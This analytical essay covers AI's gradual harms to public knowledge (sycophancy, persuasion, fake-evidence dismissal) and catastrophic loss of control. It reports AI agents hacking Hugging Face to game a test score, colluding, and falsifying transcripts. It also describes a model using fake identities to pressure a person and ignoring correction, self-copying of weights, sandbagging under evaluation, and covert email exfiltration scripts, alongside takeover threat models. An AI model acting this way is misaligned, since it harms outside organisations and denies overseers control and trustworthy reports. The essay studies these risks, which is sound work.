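Even accurate answers could change public debate if everyone received the same ones. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some could get one or several ideas from GPT-4, and others wrote without help. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most, but those stories were more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety.

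Using several companies' models may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions that had no single right answer and compared the replies of many models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Models from different companies often gave very similar replies. One likely reason is that developers train them on much of the same text and adjust them with similar methods.

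Neither experiment measured what people believe. People without AI also compare time to a river. Real users tell a chatbot about themselves, which may make its answers more varied. On factual questions, everyone should get the same answer if it is right. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT mostly gave mainstream answers to questions about two areas of physics, which is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have read a crank's website.

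People who all rely on the same model risk losing the ability to catch mistakes by comparing answers. Suppose five friends each consult a different source, each source is wrong 20 per cent of the time (an invented figure), and the errors are unrelated. If the friends go with the majority answer, they will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five get their answer from the same model, they will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time. They may also become more confident, because everyone agreed.

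AI tools also rely heavily on a few news organisations. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, describes a study by the British think tank IPPR of more than 2,500 links in the answers of four tools. On average, 34 per cent of a tool's links to news organisations went to a single brand. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited the BBC most, while ChatGPT and Gemini cited the Guardian most and never cited the BBC. Many people already got most of their news from one outlet, so this may be no narrower than what they read before. But it means a licensing deal or a blocked crawler can change which journalism many people see.

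Old opinions may also crowd out new ones. In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, Wihbey (2024) argues that democracy often depends on people expressing preferences that nobody has recorded yet, whereas models learn from records of the past. A chatbot with web search can find recent articles, but not views that people haven't yet written down. The argument is plausible, though Wihbey doesn't measure the effect.

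### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can also tell different people different things by agreeing with each of them, which researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In a guide for AI developers, the EBU and BBC list sycophancy among the faults of news answers.

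Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure of a claim and asks a chatbot, which says it is true. If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time whatever the user thinks, they should now be about 86 per cent sure. If it agrees with everybody, its answer contains no information and they should still be 60 per cent sure. A user who can't tell these two kinds of chatbot apart will become too confident when the second kind agrees with them, and so will someone with the opposite view who asks the same chatbot.

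*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that model more, so a company that made its model less agreeable might lose customers. Public complaints can push companies to reduce flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered people too much.

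### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

A chatbot instructed to persuade can change minds more effectively than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

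Relative to the comparison group, AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters did worse than AI even though they had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching from the same AI did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, and AI raised more than three times as much as canvassers did.

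The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims they had heard.

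The effect mostly faded. When 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect in their conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

A result like this can't simply be applied to a whole population. The participants were paid, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than most campaigns get. If one voter in 100 had such a conversation, average opinion would move by only about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points months later. Ordinary chatbots also aren't instructed to argue for a policy. But people talk to them repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up over repeated conversations.

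The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few human fact-checkers would have the time or detailed knowledge to answer so many people individually. Costello and others have since shown that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who sets the model's instructions.

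People may also learn from chatbots when nobody is trying to persuade them. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. This is reassuring for everyday use, because most people would otherwise have searched.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

When people know that fakes are easy to make, someone caught by a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". It can work even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician is equally likely to have taken a bribe or not. There is a 50 per cent chance that a real video will come out if the politician is guilty, and a 1 per cent chance that someone will publish a fake if the politician is innocent. A person who sees a video should then be about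 98 per cent sure of guilt. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 20 per cent, that falls to about 71 per cent, even when the video is real.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as false. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses in which the politician called the story false. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence.

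The false denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media. They may become more effective against video, because the experiments predate today's AI video, and people's confidence in video presumably depends on how hard they think it is to fake. Until someone repeats the experiments, it is reasonable to expect the liar's dividend to grow, but nobody knows by how much.

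General trust in news has nonetheless fallen. Advanced Television cites the Reuters Institute's finding that 37 per cent of people trusted most news in 2026, the lowest level since 2015. This fits the worry about fakes, but politics and many other things also affect trust. People's expectations about AI are a clearer sign that it matters. In *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo*, Santamato (2026) reports that people who thought AI would make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who thought it would make news more trustworthy by 17 percentage points.

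Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argued in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022) that too much doubt can do more harm than too much belief. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and believes 60 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false. If they become a tenth less likely to believe any given story, they lose 5.7 true beliefs on average and avoid only 0.15 false ones. Warnings about fakes could therefore leave people worse informed if the warnings make them suspicious of everything.

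### Whether fears of misinformation are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier, makes a broader case against alarm. It considers the fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it better to each person.

On quantity, they reply that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people see few of them. The people who read many are a small minority, often strongly partisan and distrustful of institutions, and they already had more than enough to read. Attention is limited, so doubling the number of false articles need not double the number that anyone reads. On quality, they note that liars could already edit photographs or put misleading captions on real ones, and that crude fakes often serve their purpose. Reliable publishers can also use AI to improve their work. On tailoring,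 they cite evidence that targeted political messages have limited effects, and note that a tailored message still has to reach its audience.

This argument is strong for material published in the hope that others will see it. Hackenburg and colleagues support much of it, since they expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness in mass campaigns. Their results weaken the claim that AI would add little to persuasion, but the decay of the persuasive effect over several months fits the view that opinions are hard to shift for long.

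The argument works less well when the chatbot is itself the source. A false article has to compete for attention, but someone who asks a chatbot a question is already waiting for the answer. Demand for falsehoods doesn't limit the harm either, because a person who wants the truth may still get a mistake. Simon has also studied this change as one of the researchers behind the 2026 Reuters Institute survey. Santamato quotes him and his co-authors as saying that their most striking finding was generative AI's growing role as an intermediary for information.

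The harm depends on how often people ask generative AI about news and how often its answers are wrong. Weekly use for news is still fairly low, far below the 38 per cent of people who use generative AI to find information of any kind. The most common news use is asking follow-up questions, which suggests that many people have already seen the story elsewhere. But use for news has tripled in two years, and in the United States it is already 12 per cent, comparable with CNN's online reach.

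Mistakes of this kind are easier to fix than scattered false articles, because one company can change the answers that all its users receive. But an update doesn't help people who have already read the wrong answer. A company that stores its users' conversations could send those people a correction, much as newspapers publish corrections.

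## How loss of control differs in cause and timing

A company can correct a faulty chatbot for all its users at once, but not after it has lost control of the chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others consider such outcomes implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

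### The route to catastrophe

In the standard account, a capable system pursues an aim its makers did not intend and has enough access to the outside world to act on it. Its overseers fail to notice, or notice but cannot stop the system. The effects then spread faster than anyone can correct them.

An AI system can develop an unintended aim when developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system can also learn an unintended aim from sound examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

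The argument that an AI system with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe relies on two ideas, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats as the basis of the case for a sudden AI takeover. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not automatically lead it to share human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The paper notes that people who make this argument seldom explain how the catastrophe would physically happen. Its own example, in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction.

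The damage a system could do also depends on what people connect it to. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to cause harm, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new computing resources for itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to grant such access early and spend less on safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented real case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products and no internet access for the agents. In July 2026 the agents reached the internet without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and a range of credentials, and later gained full administrator access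 to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, also without being told to.

OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

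The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not improve their scores.

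The incident is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agents gained access and credentials just for a test score. It is much weaker evidence that a system would try to keep such power permanently. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while at least one set its doubts aside after another agent told it to go ahead.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and their inquiry did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training or later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. A shortage of people with time to check therefore limits what anyone knows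 about this attack, just as it delays papers at arXiv.

### What has happened and what remains conjecture

In the July attack, the agents had an unintended aim and access that OpenAI had not meant to give them, and oversight failed to notice. People could still stop the agents, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs after detecting suspicious activity on 19 July.

To survive a shutdown, agents would need to keep running on computers outside their owner's control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen agents do this only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). But models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Bengio and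 colleagues also judged that agents could not yet work independently for long periods. The July attack weakens that judgement, because the agents kept projects going for days by sharing the work.

Other companies have since disclosed their own incidents, many listed in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked real organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. In Shah and colleagues' terms, these incidents look more like mistakes than misalignment, because the models did roughly what they had been told, but to real organisations.

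In a more worrying case disclosed later, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Ignoring a correction falls far short of surviving a shutdown, but overseers have already lost some control over a system if all they can do is switch it off.

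Whether such events count as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice covers cases where humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). A United Nations scientific panel uses a similar threshold, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* in the Hindustan Times. The July attack meets these definitions because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI regained control at a cost it could bear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is using the wider definition when he says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening.

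Counts of incidents need similar care. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. A rise this small could just mean that more people were looking. Some reports are also false alarms. In November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be behind a series of outages. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

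Some critics think the incidents reveal more about companies than about AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues, and the Associated Press notes that industry critics blame security lapses. OpenAI's own findings partly support these critics. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that the system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also estimates that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions. OpenAI made both estimates in hindsight. They suggest that ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the harm, but poor security doesn't explain why the agents tried to break in.

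### The two kinds of risk compared

The table compares a catastrophic loss of control with the gradual harms to knowledge and public information.

| | Gradual harms to knowledge | Catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | Many people's ordinary choices, even when the tools work as intended | A system with an aim its makers did not intend, together with oversight that fails |
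| Need for advanced capability | Low: early chatbots were enough for some harms | High: the system must plan, act on its own and resist attempts to stop it |
| Whether someone can switch off an identifiable system | Seldom, because people would move to another tool | At first, but in a catastrophe nobody can any longer |
| Type of evidence | Counts, surveys and some randomised trials | Incidents and laboratory tests for the early stages, argument for the catastrophe |
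| Who bears the cost | Reviewers, readers, publishers and future students | Outside organisations so far, everyone in a catastrophe |
| Whether fixing the model would help | With false answers and flattery, but much less with volume, lost visits or lost practice | Yes, if every developer of a dangerous model did it |

The difference in source is clearer if we apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes and ask what would have changed if one person had behaved better. If one scientist submitted fewer papers, arXiv's queue would hardly be shorter. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. If the team's observation had reached them, they might well have prevented the attack.

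The two risks are more alike in whom they harm. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests with reduced safeguards, just as moderators have no part in an author's decision to submit another paper. Both harms are externalities, so competition between companies could produce another incident even if OpenAI never repeated its mistakes.

The remedies for the two kinds of harm also overlap little. OpenAI, for example, is training models to stop when a task is impossible, stay within their permissions and distrust unauthorised instructions. None of this would bring readers back to a website or give a trainee more practice. A more reliable model could make those harms worse, because people would use it more.

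Fixing a model can also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspects but is not certain that the behaviour may come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

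### Build-up, warning and recovery time

Gradual harms and loss of control are both already present in milder forms, and neither has reached its worst. The labels often given to them, near-term for the gradual harms and long-term for loss of control, therefore no longer distinguish them. More useful measures are build-up time (how long a harm takes to grow), warning time (how long people can see it before it becomes severe) and recovery time (how long people need to repair it).

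The build-up to an event, the event itself and the recovery can differ greatly in length. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers two historical comparisons. Automated trading spread through financial markets over years before the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. In Chile, there was little public warning before the military overthrew the government in September 1973. The governing coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent only six months earlier, and the dictatorship that followed the coup lasted 17 years.

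When something grows at a steady rate, its doubling time determines how much warning people get. Let *d* be the doubling time, *N* the level at which people notice the problem and *S* the level at which it becomes severe. The warning time is then

*d* × log₂(*S*/*N*).

If people notice a problem when it is at a quarter of the severe level, it has to double twice to become severe. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled over the eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in only two. arXiv would therefore have 16 years to respond to such a problem at the earlier rate, but only 4 at the later one.

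Institutions can be much slower than that. Scientists proposed in 1974 that industrial chemicals might destroy the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989. Over those 15 years, something that doubled every eight years would have grown less than fourfold, and something that doubled every two years about 180-fold. arXiv can change its own rules in weeks, but changing how universities around the world reward publication could take a long time.

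How long catastrophic loss of control would take to build up depends heavily on whether AI systems begin to automate AI research, because each generation could then help build a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or stop (for example, because data or energy run short), continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

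The length of the tasks AI agents can complete gives a rough idea of what "its recent rate" means. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, agents would reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 160 hours, around the end of 2030. If each doubling took four months instead, they would get there in late 2028. Even then, they might not be able to automate all of AI research, because researchers also have to choose questions and judge results that no test can score.

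Other forecasts are about the danger itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to IBTimes UK, he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing a more capable swarm that was as badly misaligned as the one in July, so the forecast fails if developers fix the misalignment first. The forecast also covers only what such a swarm could do, not how likely that is. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, personally estimates a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Neither forecast can be checked against past cases the way a forecast of arXiv submissions can.

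OpenAI had a fairly long warning before the July attack but did not use it. Its agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, 60 days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A team noticed them in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. After the break-in, OpenAI took eight days to detect what was happening, by which time Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

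Governments and the public can learn of an incident months after it happens. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June, and Australia's prime minister revealed it on 24 September, complaining that the company had taken too long. Anyone can track arXiv submissions monthly, but outsiders depend on AI companies to report what happens in private tests.

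The tests may also give too little warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Developers might therefore not notice a dangerous ability until it was close to the severe level. For gradual harms, by contrast, the counts are often public, but people can spend years arguing over whether AI caused the change.

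Recovery from the July attack has been fairly quick but is not complete. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack by 20 July, a day after the alert. Five weeks later, its largest planned training run was still on hold and other research was only slowly resuming. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. In late September, OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of unauthorised behaviour, so the underlying problem had continued after the break-in.

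When agents can do serious damage in a few days, a response that takes weeks may come too late, and after a catastrophic loss of control there might be no recovery. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The gradual harms vary much more in timing. A search page can change in a day, but a field that has stopped training experts may need decades to replace them, and a quick pause would not end that shortage.

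### Cases that fit neither column

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer direct it. Passive loss of control, also called gradual disempowerment, falls between the table's two columns. Like the gradual harms, it results from many people's choices, and switching off a single system would not stop it. But it requires AI capable enough to make important decisions in people's place, and its outcome could be as hard to reverse as a takeover.

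Gradual loss of control is hard to prevent at the source. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that people want the general abilities that make it possible, so most of the work would have to go into managing how society uses those abilities. For a sudden takeover, by contrast, the paper proposes taking most precautions before the system exists, for example by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

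The gradual harms to knowledge have at least as much in common with what that paper calls environmental risk. Both fall on outsiders and build up continuously, without a single triggering event. However, the paper uses its labels inconsistently, describing the competence behind gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in its summary.

Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that doesn't require them to choose between sudden and gradual loss of control. They treat an organisation as a control loop, in which a controller gives instructions, something carries them out, and sensors report the result. Control can fail when the reports are wrong or late, even if every part works as its designers intended. For example, a hospital manager might approve an AI system's schedules each week using summaries that the same system writes. If the summaries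 slowly became less informative, the manager could still reject a schedule but would no longer have good grounds for doing so. So far, the researchers have worked out this analysis only for a simple loop, not for groups of agents or systems that improve themselves.

The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent, but hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, and they influenced each other's aims. An agent that would have given up alone could continue because others had shared what they knew. This resembles a structural risk, except that one company ran all the agents and could stop them.

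People could also cause a loss of control on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention that users might instruct a system to escape oversight, either out of malice or because they have grown attached to it and think its restrictions are wrong. This would begin as misuse, but the user might soon be as unable to stop the system as anyone else.

A smaller incident from July belongs in both categories. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. A single false tip does little harm, but thousands would leave detectives with much the same problem as arXiv's moderators. Switching off one company's agents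 would help only if those agents had sent most of the tips.

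## Whether gradual harm can end in catastrophe

Weak papers, abandoned forums and poorly trained novices each do limited damage, but some researchers argue that gradual harms from AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Accumulated damage could leave societies too weak to survive a shock, institutions could stop needing people and so stop serving them, or today's AI could make other dangers, such as pandemics, harder to deal with.

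### Damage that builds up until a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture of a sudden AI takeover with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms add up until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI causes many separate harms in economies, politics and military affairs, none of them catastrophic alone.
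2. These harms make one another worse and gradually weaken societies' ability to recover from shocks.
3. Severe shocks will keep happening.
4. In a weakened and closely connected world, one shock can start failures that spread everywhere and that nobody can repair.

She concludes that harms which seem merely social or ethical could together end in an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2040, in which a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets that AI has already made unstable then crash. People who have stopped trusting what they read and see start to riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Damage to public information makes the response to the crisis much worse, though it doesn't start the crisis. The scenario also relies on criminals, bioterrorists and governments that misuse AI, so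 it gives little reason to think that everyday use of chatbots and writing tools would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A simple model shows how much weaker resilience could matter. Let *q* be the chance of a severe shock in any year and *f* the chance that society fails to absorb it. The chance of at least one collapse in *n* years is then

1 − (1 − *qf*)^*n*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 10 per cent. The chance of collapse over 20 years is then about 4 per cent if *f* stays at 2 per cent, and about 18 per cent if *f* stays at 10 per cent. If *f* rises steadily from 2 to 10 per cent over those years, as the word "accumulative" suggests, the chance is about 11 per cent. None of these results depends on any single AI system being dangerous.

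But a collapse is existential only if people can never recover from it. If recovery were impossible after one collapse in 100, the 18 per cent chance of collapse would mean only about a 0.2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. Those same connections also let less damaged regions help the others.

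### Replacing the invented numbers

To estimate *q* and *f*, researchers would need a fixed definition of a severe shock and a record of how often societies failed to absorb one. They would also need to show that AI had changed *f*, for example by comparing recovery in similar places that relied on AI to different degrees. They cannot count how many global collapses are permanent, because no global collapse has ever happened.

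Even a long record would be weak evidence about *f*. The chance of the world going through ten severe shocks without collapsing would be about 82 per cent if *f* were 2 per cent and 35 per cent if it were 10 per cent. A century of survival would therefore only slightly favour the lower number.

A more practical approach is to measure what resilience depends on. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of the conditions that make a country vulnerable, its capacity to cope just after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For a cyberattack, for example, these would cover the country's reliance on digital services, its supply of security professionals and its training of future ones.

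They tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified some weaknesses, such as health stockpiles, but could not tell whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard or comparable scores for other countries. The trial also covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, at a single point in time. To test the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would have to repeat such measurements over many years and add measurements related to knowledge, such as how long false findings stay uncorrected, how many people can do essential work without AI, and how many follow accurate advice in an emergency.

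Kasirzadeh accepts that nobody has yet identified the thresholds or warning signs of collapse, and suggests computer simulations as a next step. She sees the complexity of her account as an advantage because it makes the account more realistic than a story about one rogue machine. But a realistic hypothesis can still be untestable, and without a threshold almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm this one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to people's repeated conversations with AI, but describes its scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

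### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no shock and could happen while the economy was growing. In outline, they argue that:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
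2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles, and firms and governments that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people will have less power to steer them, and institutions will have less reason to serve people.
4. Institutions influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others instead of being corrected by them.

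They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society, and might eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, are the clearest evidence offered for the claim that dependence on citizens helps to keep governments responsive. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can listen to them less and use its other income to keep the army and the elite loyal. But rentier states still need people as soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

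The argument that institutions would fail to correct one another is more original. Suppose AI replaced most workers and the state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income. The income would protect people from poverty, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because solving the economic problem makes it more important, and harder, to keep the government responsive.

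They also describe how expecting automation could weaken skills before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage of trained workers gives employers another reason to use AI, even if the expectation was too optimistic.

The argument depends most on AI replacing people in nearly every role. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, so earlier machines did not replace people this widely. A long fall in this share would be a warning, though it could have other causes. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

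Low human influence would not by itself be a catastrophe. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A parliament that lets AI draft its laws has lost some control, but could recover it if its members still understood the laws and could stop using the AI.

Other researchers have begun to study how individuals come to rely on AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a version of Kulveit and colleagues' central feedback loop, in which a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at real chatbot use and notes that following advice is disempowering only in some cases, such as when the advice distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. The paper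 describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than this, so harmful conversations are at most an early sign of it.

### Today's AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They borrow the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons. Their argument is roughly this:

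1. The danger from pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons depends partly on how well governments and the public respond.
2. Today's AI can leave people misinformed and divided, and can increase tension between states.
3. Misinformation, division and tension make a good response less likely.

Today's AI can therefore raise existential risk, even if nobody ever builds a system with human-level general intelligence.

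Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed people to wear masks, stay at home and get vaccinated while conspiracy theories spread on social media. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, so they were mostly concerned with algorithms that choose posts and search results. Their argument applies to chatbots only as far as chatbots mislead people in similar ways. The evidence that most people see little misinformation also weakens their argument.

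The conclusion is easy to accept partly because it is so modest. A factor that raised a risk from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent would meet the definition. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen largely leave out AI's benefits and do not try to estimate its net effect. For example, a model that helped scientists find a vaccine sooner might reduce the danger from a pandemic more than misinformation increased it.

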